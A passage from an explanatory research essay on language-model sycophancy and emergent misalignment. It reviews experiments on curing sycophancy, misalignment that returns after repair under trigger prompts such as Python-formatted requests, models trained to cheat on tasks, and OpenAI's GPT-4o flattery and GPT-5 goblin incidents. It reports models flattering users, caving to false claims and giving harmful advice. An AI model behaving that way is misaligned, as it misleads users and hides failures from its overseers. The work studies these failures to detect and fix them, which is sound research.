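On the opinion questions, the models matched the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 points less often than before. The three larger models also rejected almost all the false sums, whatever the user believed, although the added data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model began to endorse the false sums every time. Wei and colleagues think it may have been too small to judge the claims, which would have made the filter useless. The filter did matter for one 62-billion-parameter model, which behaved erratically on the sums without it.

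The tests cannot rule out that the models learned to disagree too much. Every sum was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums, but in early trials the models could not reliably recognise them as correct, even when the prompt included no user's opinion.

Some of the improvement may also depend on the prompt format. The largest gains came on the sums and the questions about language research, whose prompts most resembled the added examples. Gains on politics and philosophy were smaller but still noticeable.

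The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of extra training on sycophancy. Wei and colleagues trained the models for another 1,000 steps on instruction data alone, but they report only the effect on general benchmarks. Since instruction data had increased sycophancy in the first place, more of it probably would not have produced the improvement. Training on examples in the new format with the users' opinions removed would be a stronger control than training on instruction data alone.

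### Why a cure does not identify the cause

A developer who got this result with a model trained on human comparisons might reason as follows:

1. If comparisons that rewarded agreement made the model sycophantic, then adding examples that reward the truth would make it less sycophantic.
2. Adding such examples did make it less sycophantic.
3. Therefore, comparisons that rewarded agreement made the model sycophantic.

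Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the added examples might also reduce sycophancy that has another cause. To make the argument valid, the developer would need a stronger first premise, that the examples would help *only* if the comparisons were to blame. Flan-PaLM is a counterexample to that premise, because the examples helped even though its training included no such comparisons.

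The result is only very weak evidence that the comparisons caused the sycophancy. Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that the comparisons or something else caused it, and expects the added data to work 90% of the time if the comparisons were the cause and 85% of the time if they weren't. Success then raises the probability that the comparisons were the cause from 50% to only 51%.

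Doctors face the same problem when they infer a disease from the drug that relieves it. Nitroglycerin relieves chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries, but it can also relieve pain from spasms of the oesophagus, so a patient who feels better after taking it may have a healthy heart. Relief is good evidence for a diagnosis only if the drug works for that disease and not for others that cause the same symptoms. Similarly, training directly on correct answers is likely to help with sycophancy from many sources.

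In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) reduced sycophancy to near zero in six models without any training, by prompting them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This result cannot show that anything was wrong with the models' training data.

### What a successful addition does show

Wei and colleagues' result shows that more data can change the behaviour. It also shows that the larger models did not get the sums wrong through lack of knowledge, since they could already recognise the false ones when nobody gave an opinion. After a short period of training on unrelated claims, they could also do so when the user was wrong.

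Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found further evidence that models often know the right answer even when they go along with a wrong one. Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 49% of the time on multiple-choice questions whose prompts suggested a wrong answer. Patching in its activations from the same questions without the suggestion raised this to 86%, without any training.

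### Sycophancy from comparisons that reward correction

To learn what causes a failure, researchers have to vary the suspected cause. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

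For about half of the DPO data, Ai2 had used Qwen3 32B to write every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B to write every rejected one, without a rater comparing them. Blank and colleagues checked whether the data still rewarded agreement, which Shapira and colleagues proposed as the cause of sycophancy after RLHF. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred response 10.6% of the time, so the labels mostly rewarded correcting the user.

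The larger Qwen model, however, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. To test whether this difference mattered, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student trained with the original Qwen pair gave in 35% of the time, but reversing the labels reduced this to 0.6%, well below the rate before DPO.

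Deleting up to 60,000 comparisons chosen with Xiao and Aranguri's activation method had little effect, probably because almost every comparison slightly reflected the difference between the teachers. If a developer had added Wei and colleagues' data to this model and seen sycophancy fall, they would have been wrong to conclude that raters who liked agreement had caused the sycophancy.

Human preferences may still contribute in other models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score how much the responses in three human-labelled datasets validated the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred the more validating response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

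| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and part of it comes from cases where the user is right. The large figure for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena fits the earlier finding that its voters tend to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so they did not measure how much sycophancy these votes produce. Singhal and colleagues found with length that a weak preference can still have a strong effect.

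Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of inappropriate agreement outside the training data. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by 7 points.

### Additions that would reveal more

A more informative experiment would train four models, one for each combination of keeping or removing the suspect comparisons and adding or leaving out the counter-examples. The table gives invented rates of sycophancy for three possible causes.

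| Cause | Neither | Comparisons only | Counter-examples only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The comparisons | 10% | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| The base model | 40% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Either one is enough | 40% | 40% | 5% | 15% |

Adding counter-examples to the existing data lowers sycophancy from 40% to 15% in every row, so this test alone cannot distinguish the causes. Training without the comparisons identifies the cause in the top row, where the rate falls to 10%, but it cannot separate the other two rows, where the rate stays at 40%. Making both changes separates them. Once the counter-examples have weakened the base model's tendency, removing the comparisons lowers the rate from 15% to 5% in the bottom row and has no effect in the middle row.

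Each model trained on counter-examples also needs a control trained on matched irrelevant data, such as the same claims and answers without the users' opinions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show why in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". As a control, they trained on the same answers with no hints in the prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, the control produced two thirds of the improvement on the hint used in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, it made the model follow hints more.

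Testing other forms of sycophancy would show how general the change is. If raters had rewarded any way of pleasing the user, the model should also overpraise poor work and give in to flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from praising the user, and cites evidence that models handle the two through separable internal mechanisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that the internal pathway also depends on the kind of social pressure, and that flattery and appeals to status have the strongest effects. A fix for agreement with stated opinions could therefore leave flattery unchanged. A fix that worked on only one form of sycophancy would suggest that the model had learned something narrow, though one that worked on every form would still not identify their source.

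### Consistency training

Wei and colleagues needed to know which claims were true. Consistency training removes this requirement by using the model's own answers as targets. In the version that Irpan and colleagues call bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), developers record the model's answer to a question without a hint, then train it to give that answer when the prompt contains a hint. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's activations on the prompt with the hint to match those on the prompt without it.

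Irpan and colleagues tried both methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two reduced sycophancy about equally well, with little or no loss of general knowledge. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse in nearly every case, which is another sign that the choice of teacher affects the result. Neither method uses any information about where the sycophancy came from.

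Both methods assume that the model behaves well when there is no hint. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it does not. They first made models sycophantic by training them on math problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, so correctly labeled data was enough to produce the failure.

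Consistency training made these models more sycophantic on average, by 18.8 points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT. The BCT increase is less certain, because sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to the models' answers to the clean prompts, which were often already sycophantic, so training on them reinforced the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues had started from ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound.

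### Learning to disagree too much

A model can also become less sycophantic by ignoring users' opinions altogether, and Wei and colleagues' filter makes this easy to learn. After filtering, the model's own answer to every claim is correct, so any user who disagrees with it is wrong. A model that always keeps its own answer therefore fits all the added data. The same is true of BCT by design, since the target is always the answer the model would have given without the user's opinion.

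Real users are sometimes right when the model is wrong. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time on some type of yes-or-no question, independently of the model. The user's disagreement should then lower the log-odds of the model's answer by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A model that was 99% confident should keep its answer with 96% confidence, but one that was only 60% confident should drop to 27% and switch. In Wei and colleagues' data, the user is right only half the time, so the model should never adjust its confidence in response to the user's opinion.

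Gupta and colleagues tested for this problem with four kinds of consistency training on two small models. They took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and added one pointing to either the correct option or another wrong one. After training, both kinds of hint had lost about the same amount of influence. Using the correct answers to choose better training targets did not solve this, because the models then kept more of their response to both good and bad hints.

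In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to evidence instead of bare hints. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. They then used DPO to train four models to resist objections, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset.

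| Training data | Gives in to objections | Corrects itself, given a note | Corrects itself, same note as the user's claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resist objections | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training this model only on resistance made it much worse at learning from evidence, and adding examples of learning from evidence prevented the damage. Results elsewhere were mixed. Resistance training reduced giving in for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence in at least one of the two formats, though some of these losses were only a few points. Resistance training improved both behaviours for the same Llama model on questions about obscure facts. Training on both kinds of example was also unreliable, especially for Qwen3 8B, which had rarely given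 in before this training.

Leading models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. A stronger model has less reason to change its answers, which may explain part of the gap, but Opus 5 was also less likely to change them when it should have.

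The trade-off may be smaller when models can reason before they answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that giving in and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has no room to finish its reasoning. With enough room, they no longer move together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter with no reasoning, so their results may exaggerate the trade-off for models that reason first.

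Many tests cannot detect overcorrection. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), every user opinion in the sycophancy test favours a wrong answer, as in Wei and colleagues' sums, so ignoring the opinion can only raise a model's score. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a change to a Llama model's activations that was meant to reduce sycophancy. The change passed this kind of one-sided test, but it also made the model agree less with true statements.

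Tests and training data would both be better if they included users who are right as well as users who are wrong. The training data would include some questions on which the model is wrong and should accept the user's correction. Gupta and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments in which half of the hints were correct and the model was rewarded for the right answer whether or not the hint was correct. Those models resisted incorrect hints and still did well when the hint was correct.

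## Behaviours that are suppressed and can return

Wei and colleagues showed that Flan-PaLM became less sycophantic after extra training, but they did not show how easily the sycophancy could return. A model can pass a test for a failure while keeping most of what produced it, and an unusual prompt or a little more training may then bring the failure back. Two detailed examples are toxic language in GPT-2, where researchers located some of the weights involved, and emergent misalignment, where researchers caused the failure themselves.

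### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the weights that lead GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to write insults and obscenities. Each of its 24 layers has a block containing 4,096 pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v. Given the model's internal state x, the block outputs

g(x · k₁)v₁ + g(x · k₂)v₂ + …

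where g is close to zero unless x points in roughly the same direction as the key. Each value vector makes certain words more likely, and its key determines when the value has an effect.

To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 labelled comments to separate toxic from harmless ones. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The value vectors closest to the probe's direction promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the model's final state lowered the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

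Training the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations then lowered the score to 0.208. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny changes across the layers had together shifted x away from the toxic keys.

If so, making those keys easier to activate should undo the training. Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of them by ten. The model has 98,304 keys in total. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before the training, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

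The means of producing toxic language had therefore survived DPO. But *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that avoiding these vectors accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect. Patching several pretrained models with the activations their toxic neurons had after DPO reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of the drop in toxicity, so most of the drop came from other parts of the network. Multiplying a key by ten might also add new toxicity instead of releasing what DPO had held back. Making the same edit to the original GPT-2 would help to tell which. If its score also rose by 0.25, the edit would be a general way to make a model toxic.

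Work on larger models supports part of this account. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to comply with nearly all harmful requests. Reinforcement learning suppressed refusal but left the models' safety judgements and internal representations largely intact, and prompts to reflect on safety still had an unusually strong effect. SFT on harmful answers changed the representations much more, so how much survives depends on the training method.

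*SafeEvo* (2026) found that base models already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests before any safety training, but that the circuit for refusal (the components that together produce it) changes during that training. Circuits from neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by 98% at the start and by 78% after 20 checkpoints. Safety training may therefore do more in these models than bypass a fixed mechanism.

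### Emergent misalignment and an unrelated cure

Rosser and Lee used emergent misalignment as a positive control. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

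In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repaired such a model by fine-tuning it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 training steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned when it was trained on the code, and 0.5% when it was trained on the health advice. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place, 200 in another and "a few hundred" in the abstract, while 35 steps of four examples make 140. Even 200 is about 3% of the number used to make the model misaligned.

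Health advice is unrelated to insecure code, so the repair data did not have to resemble the data that caused the misalignment. A developer who saw health advice fix the model, and did not know about the insecure code, could easily have wrongly blamed bad health advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested more widely whether repair data has to be related to the source of misalignment, by pairing 12 sources with 12 repair datasets in three models. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not they were related to the source.

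The repair also left some effects of the original training. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while data from the same domain does more to reverse the original training.

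Even training on the same data with its labels reversed may not return a model to its original state. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on a harmful dataset, then on the same dataset with preferred and rejected responses swapped, and repeated the cycle. The swapped data was the most effective repair tested on that model. But with each round, harmful training made the model less unsafe than it had the round before, and the repair left it less safe, until the scores settled. Continuing to train a model on reversed labels is therefore a different experiment from what Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2, which was to reverse the labels and train again from an earlier checkpoint.

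### Defining suppression

A failure is suppressed if the repaired model passes the usual test but still differs measurably from a model that never had the failure. The repaired model might relearn the failure from fewer examples, show it on unfamiliar prompts, or more strongly activate internal features linked to it.

The best comparison is a model trained on the repair data but not on the harmful data, because the repair can affect all of these measurements. Researchers can train such a model with little compute for emergent misalignment, but for GPT-2's toxicity they would have to pretrain a new model on text without insults.

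### How quickly the failure returns

A relearning test trains the repaired model and a comparison model on the harmful data and counts how many examples each needs to reach a chosen failure rate. If the repaired model needs 50 and the comparison model needs 500, the repair left most of the earlier learning in place.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports a related test on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on harmful advice for different lengths of time, then on correct advice until its misalignment was within three percentage points of the starting level, and then on the harmful advice again. The longer the first exposure had been, the faster the misalignment returned. A few training steps were enough to bring it back fully.

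Their theory explains how models with the same score can relapse at different speeds. In the simplest case, an answer is a single word. Let S be the chance of a good answer, π⁺ the distribution over good answers and π⁻ the distribution over bad ones. The model's overall distribution is

π = S π⁺ + (1 − S) π⁻

A behavioural test measures only S, so a repair can restore S and leave π⁻ altered. If training resumes on data with distribution p, the data pushes S up or down in proportion to S(1 − S)(π⁺ − π⁻) · p. (This version assumes that training on one answer does not affect similar ones.)

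Suppose two models each give a bad answer 2% of the time, and the harmful data consists of one particular bad answer. That answer makes up 5% of the bad answers from the model that never saw this data, and 50% of those from the repaired model. Both models get the same test score, but training on the harmful data pushes the repaired one towards bad answers ten times as strongly.

Huang and colleagues looked for such a residue in Gemma 2 2B. Once the model's behaviour had returned to its starting level, they measured the probability it still assigned to the harmful training answers. After the longest exposure, each token in those answers was about 20% more probable on average than in a model never trained on them, and results were similar for all three random seeds. Some of this increase could come from the repair data, since correct advice may share the style of harmful advice and the comparison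 model had trained on neither. The effect did not grow steadily with longer exposure to harmful advice, although it did grow steadily with exposure in their other experiments, on safety and on the sentiment of film reviews.

The quick return of a failure is weak evidence of suppression if a model that never had the failure would learn it almost as quickly. This is plausible for emergent misalignment, because ordinary models already have internal features for villainous characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked such features to stories of villains and domination in web text. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

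The test can also make a suppressed failure look permanently removed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples repaired the model, which then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the repaired model misaligned again.

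### Unfamiliar prompts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, compared two remedies for the effects of training on insecure code: mixing the code with ordinary chat, and training on chat afterwards. They asked the repaired models the usual eight test questions, then asked them again with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The second version resembles the insecure code.

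| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, Python format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing chat data into the training hid the misalignment but left much of it in place. Training on chat data afterwards worked far better. The remaining 0.41% rate of misaligned answers is about ten times the rate on the usual questions, but it amounts to only about ten answers out of 2,400 across three models. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the remaining misalignment is probably real, though small.

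In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a larger difference between settings, in work that Dubiński and colleagues cite. They gave RLHF safety training to models that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on tasks. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Testing with unfamiliar prompts can miss a failure if nobody thinks of the right prompt. Developers who do not know which data was harmful are unlikely to think to ask for Python strings. Some triggers would be hard to guess even with the data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues tried to keep GPT-4.1 from adopting a Hitler persona by training it with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character". The persona then usually did not appear, but an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back.

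If a developer already suspects a dataset, however, this test can help diagnose the failure. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip. A failure that returns around fish suggests that the fish recipes caused it, which a successful repair would not show. This test needs a comparison model too, because some prompts provoke bad answers from any model.

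### Internal features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase in activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If the feature stayed more active in a repaired model than in the comparison model, that would be a sign that the misalignment had been suppressed.

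The feature also gave an early warning, rising when only 5% of the training data was harmful and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An active feature therefore does not prove that the model will misbehave, and a developer would need other evidence to know whether a slight increase matters.

A model can represent the same trait in more than one way, so a failure can remain even when the feature linked to it is inactive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts to penalise misaligned features during training. One stopped working by the second pass through the data, and the other failed because the trait reappeared along different internal directions. The study's method, which removes a whole set of directions instead of discouraging their use, still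 worked after a second pass.

Researchers also have to choose the right internal sign of a change in behaviour. Earlier work linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates. Rao and colleagues found such a turn, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and similar turns occurred throughout training whether the model was getting better or worse.

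### Is suppression good enough?

A developer who only wants a safe product may reasonably argue that a failure nobody sees does no harm. A remaining failure rate of 0.41% under an unusual prompt may be acceptable for a chatbot whose weights nobody outside the company can change, depending on how harmful the answers are.

A suppressed behaviour is riskier in an open model or one that customers can fine-tune, because a few steps of harmful training may be enough to restore it. The developer's later training could restore it by accident. Whether a prompt is unusual also depends on the product, since a coding assistant routinely gets requests for Python.

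Suppressing a behaviour does not identify its cause, even when the suppression works perfectly. A developer who repairs GPT-4o by training it on health advice, but keeps the insecure code in the training set, has a well-behaved model and a dataset that can cause the same failure in the next one. To find the cause, the developer has to return to the model as it was before training on the suspect data and train it without that data. When Wang and colleagues trained the original GPT-4o on secure code instead, it did not become misaligned, which is clear evidence that the insecure code caused the failure.

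## GPT-4o sycophancy and GPT-5 goblins: several changes made at once

Wang and colleagues could test the effect of insecure code by itself, but a company updating a commercial chatbot usually changes many things together. OpenAI has described two failures after such updates, in which GPT-4o flattered its users and GPT-5 kept mentioning goblins. The company suspected a reward in each case, but it has not reported retraining either model with only that reward removed.

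### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

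In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

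The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause. Users may click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and Chatbot Arena's voters also tended to favour agreement with a mistaken user. But OpenAI gives no figure for how strongly the new reward favoured agreement, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

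### What the rollback could show

The rollback put the old model back in service. If the flattery stopped when the old model returned, something that differed between the two models must have caused it. That is good evidence against the update as a whole, even though OpenAI published no sycophancy rates from before and after. (The new system prompt had already reduced the problem by then, so users may have noticed an improvement before the rollback began.)

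But the rollback undid every change at once, so the result would have been the same whether the thumbs-up reward had caused all the sycophancy, the newer data had caused it, or changes that were harmless separately had caused it together.

OpenAI normally tests small changes individually before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Those results don't rule out any of the changes as a cause of the sycophancy, because OpenAI's launch process didn't test for it. Even the finished update looked good in general behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

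Each change on its own might have passed even a good sycophancy test. Suppose that in the old version, an agreeing answer gets 0.8 less reward than a correcting one. One change adds a thumbs-up reward that gives the agreeing answer 0.5 more, and another halves the weight of the main reward. The table uses the idealised RLHF formula from earlier, with stronger optimisation (β = 10) and a starting model that agrees half the time.

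| Training | Score lead for agreement | Agreement after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | −0.8 | 0.03% |
| Thumbs-up reward added | −0.3 | 5% |
| Main reward halved | −0.4 | 2% |
| Both changes | +0.1 | 73% |

With either change alone, the answer that corrects the user still scores higher, so the model rarely agrees with a wrong user. With both, the agreeing answer scores slightly higher, and strong optimisation turns that small lead into a large increase in agreement. Undoing the thumbs-up reward would cut agreement from 73% to 2%, and undoing the other change would cut it to 5%, so each change appears to account for nearly all of the sycophancy. If the failure were overdetermined, with each change sufficient to cause it, undoing only one would have had no effect.

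With three changes, there are eight possible versions of the model: the old one, three with a single change, three with a pair and one with all three. OpenAI's earlier tests suggest that it had already trained versions with single changes. If it kept them, it could have measured their sycophancy without new training. The pairs would probably have needed new training runs. Training every combination becomes impractical as the number of changes grows, as it does when deleting groups of data. With ten changes, leaving out one at a time would take only ten runs and would find any change that was necessary for the failure, though it would miss a cause if another change was enough to produce the failure without it.

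### Where the goblins appeared

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more detailed investigation of the second failure. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used these words in metaphors. One goblin in an answer was harmless, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

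ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt describing how the model should behave. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

This association is very strong, but it is not yet evidence about training. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and a model with those instructions might mention goblins even if no reward had ever favoured them.

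According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default. They fell with Efficient and Professional. Because mentions also rose with personalities other than Nerdy, the Nerdy prompt alone cannot explain the increase.

### How a reward could have spread them

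To look for a cause, OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Training on this reward could therefore have made the words more common.

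The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or playfulness more generally. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring both versions. Goblins would spread in either case, but the fix depends on which explanation is right. OpenAI could correct and keep a reward that favours the words, but one that favours playfulness might keep introducing new verbal habits.

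OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, which left the goblins in other conversations unexplained. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that a style learned under the Nerdy prompt had transferred to other conversations.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is that two rates rose together. Another part of training that encouraged colourful metaphors could have raised both. The missing control is a second training run without the Nerdy reward. If the model in that run rarely mentioned goblins when the prompt was absent, the reward would be the likely cause.

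The figures for the released models also don't fit well with an equal relative rise. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions became about 40 times as common with the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common with the default one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the training curves, which come from samples taken during training, and the released versions may have differed in many ways. Still, the transfer may have been much weaker in ordinary use than the training curves suggest.

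### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. This intervention changed the prompt, not the training. If everyone who had used Nerdy switched to other personalities and got goblins at the usual rate for those, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights. The drop therefore confirms that the prompt brought goblins out, but it doesn't test the role of the reward.

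GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did after the change. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The ranking site Arena, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, also saw the frequent goblin mentions in its own traffic, where GPT-5.5 ran without that instruction.

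The rise in GPT-5.5 shows that users no longer had to choose the Nerdy prompt to get goblins, but not what taught the model to produce them. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it traced the problem to the reward, so the training may have included the reward, older models' goblin-filled responses, or both.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered its training data for creature words. It describes these as parts of one fix and reports no training run with only one of the two changes. Even if the next model stopped mentioning goblins, that would not show whether both changes were needed.

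No one seems to have published a goblin rate for any model after GPT-5.5. A July 2026 review of GPT-5.6, thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, includes an OpenAI employee's joke that people are not paying enough attention to "goblinbench", but gives no figures.

### When outputs become training data

Developers often use a model's responses as SFT data for later models. OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop that strengthens a small habit. A reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses mention goblins, and the model learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its responses then enter the SFT data, which makes the next model more likely to write about goblins even before it is trained with a reward.

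When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the examples came from earlier models. The Gemini experiments showed that a student model can inherit its teacher's habits, but how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from training on earlier models' outputs is unknown.

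A calculation shows why such a loop makes the cause hard to test. Suppose each generation trains on the previous one's responses and mentions goblins at 0.8 times the rate in that data, and the reward adds 2 percentage points. The first generation trains on data without goblins, so only the reward has an effect, and 2% of its responses mention them. In the second, the data contributes 1.6% and the reward adds 2 points, for a rate of 3.6%. The table gives four possible versions of the third generation.

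| SFT data for the third generation | Reward kept | Reward removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Filtered | 2.0% | 0% |

Without the reward, there would never have been any goblins. Yet removing it from the third generation leaves a rate of 2.9%, which is higher than when the reward was the only source. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that most of the problem had another cause. With the reward gone, the habit would halve about every three generations. If each generation copied the habit in full, it would never fade without filtering.

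Removing the reward could have an even smaller effect in practice. If the inherited responses had already taught the model to mention goblins wherever they might fit, the reward could not strengthen the habit further, so removing it would change nothing. Filtering alone removes the inherited goblins, but the reward then creates new ones, which enter the next generation's data.

### A small goblin experiment

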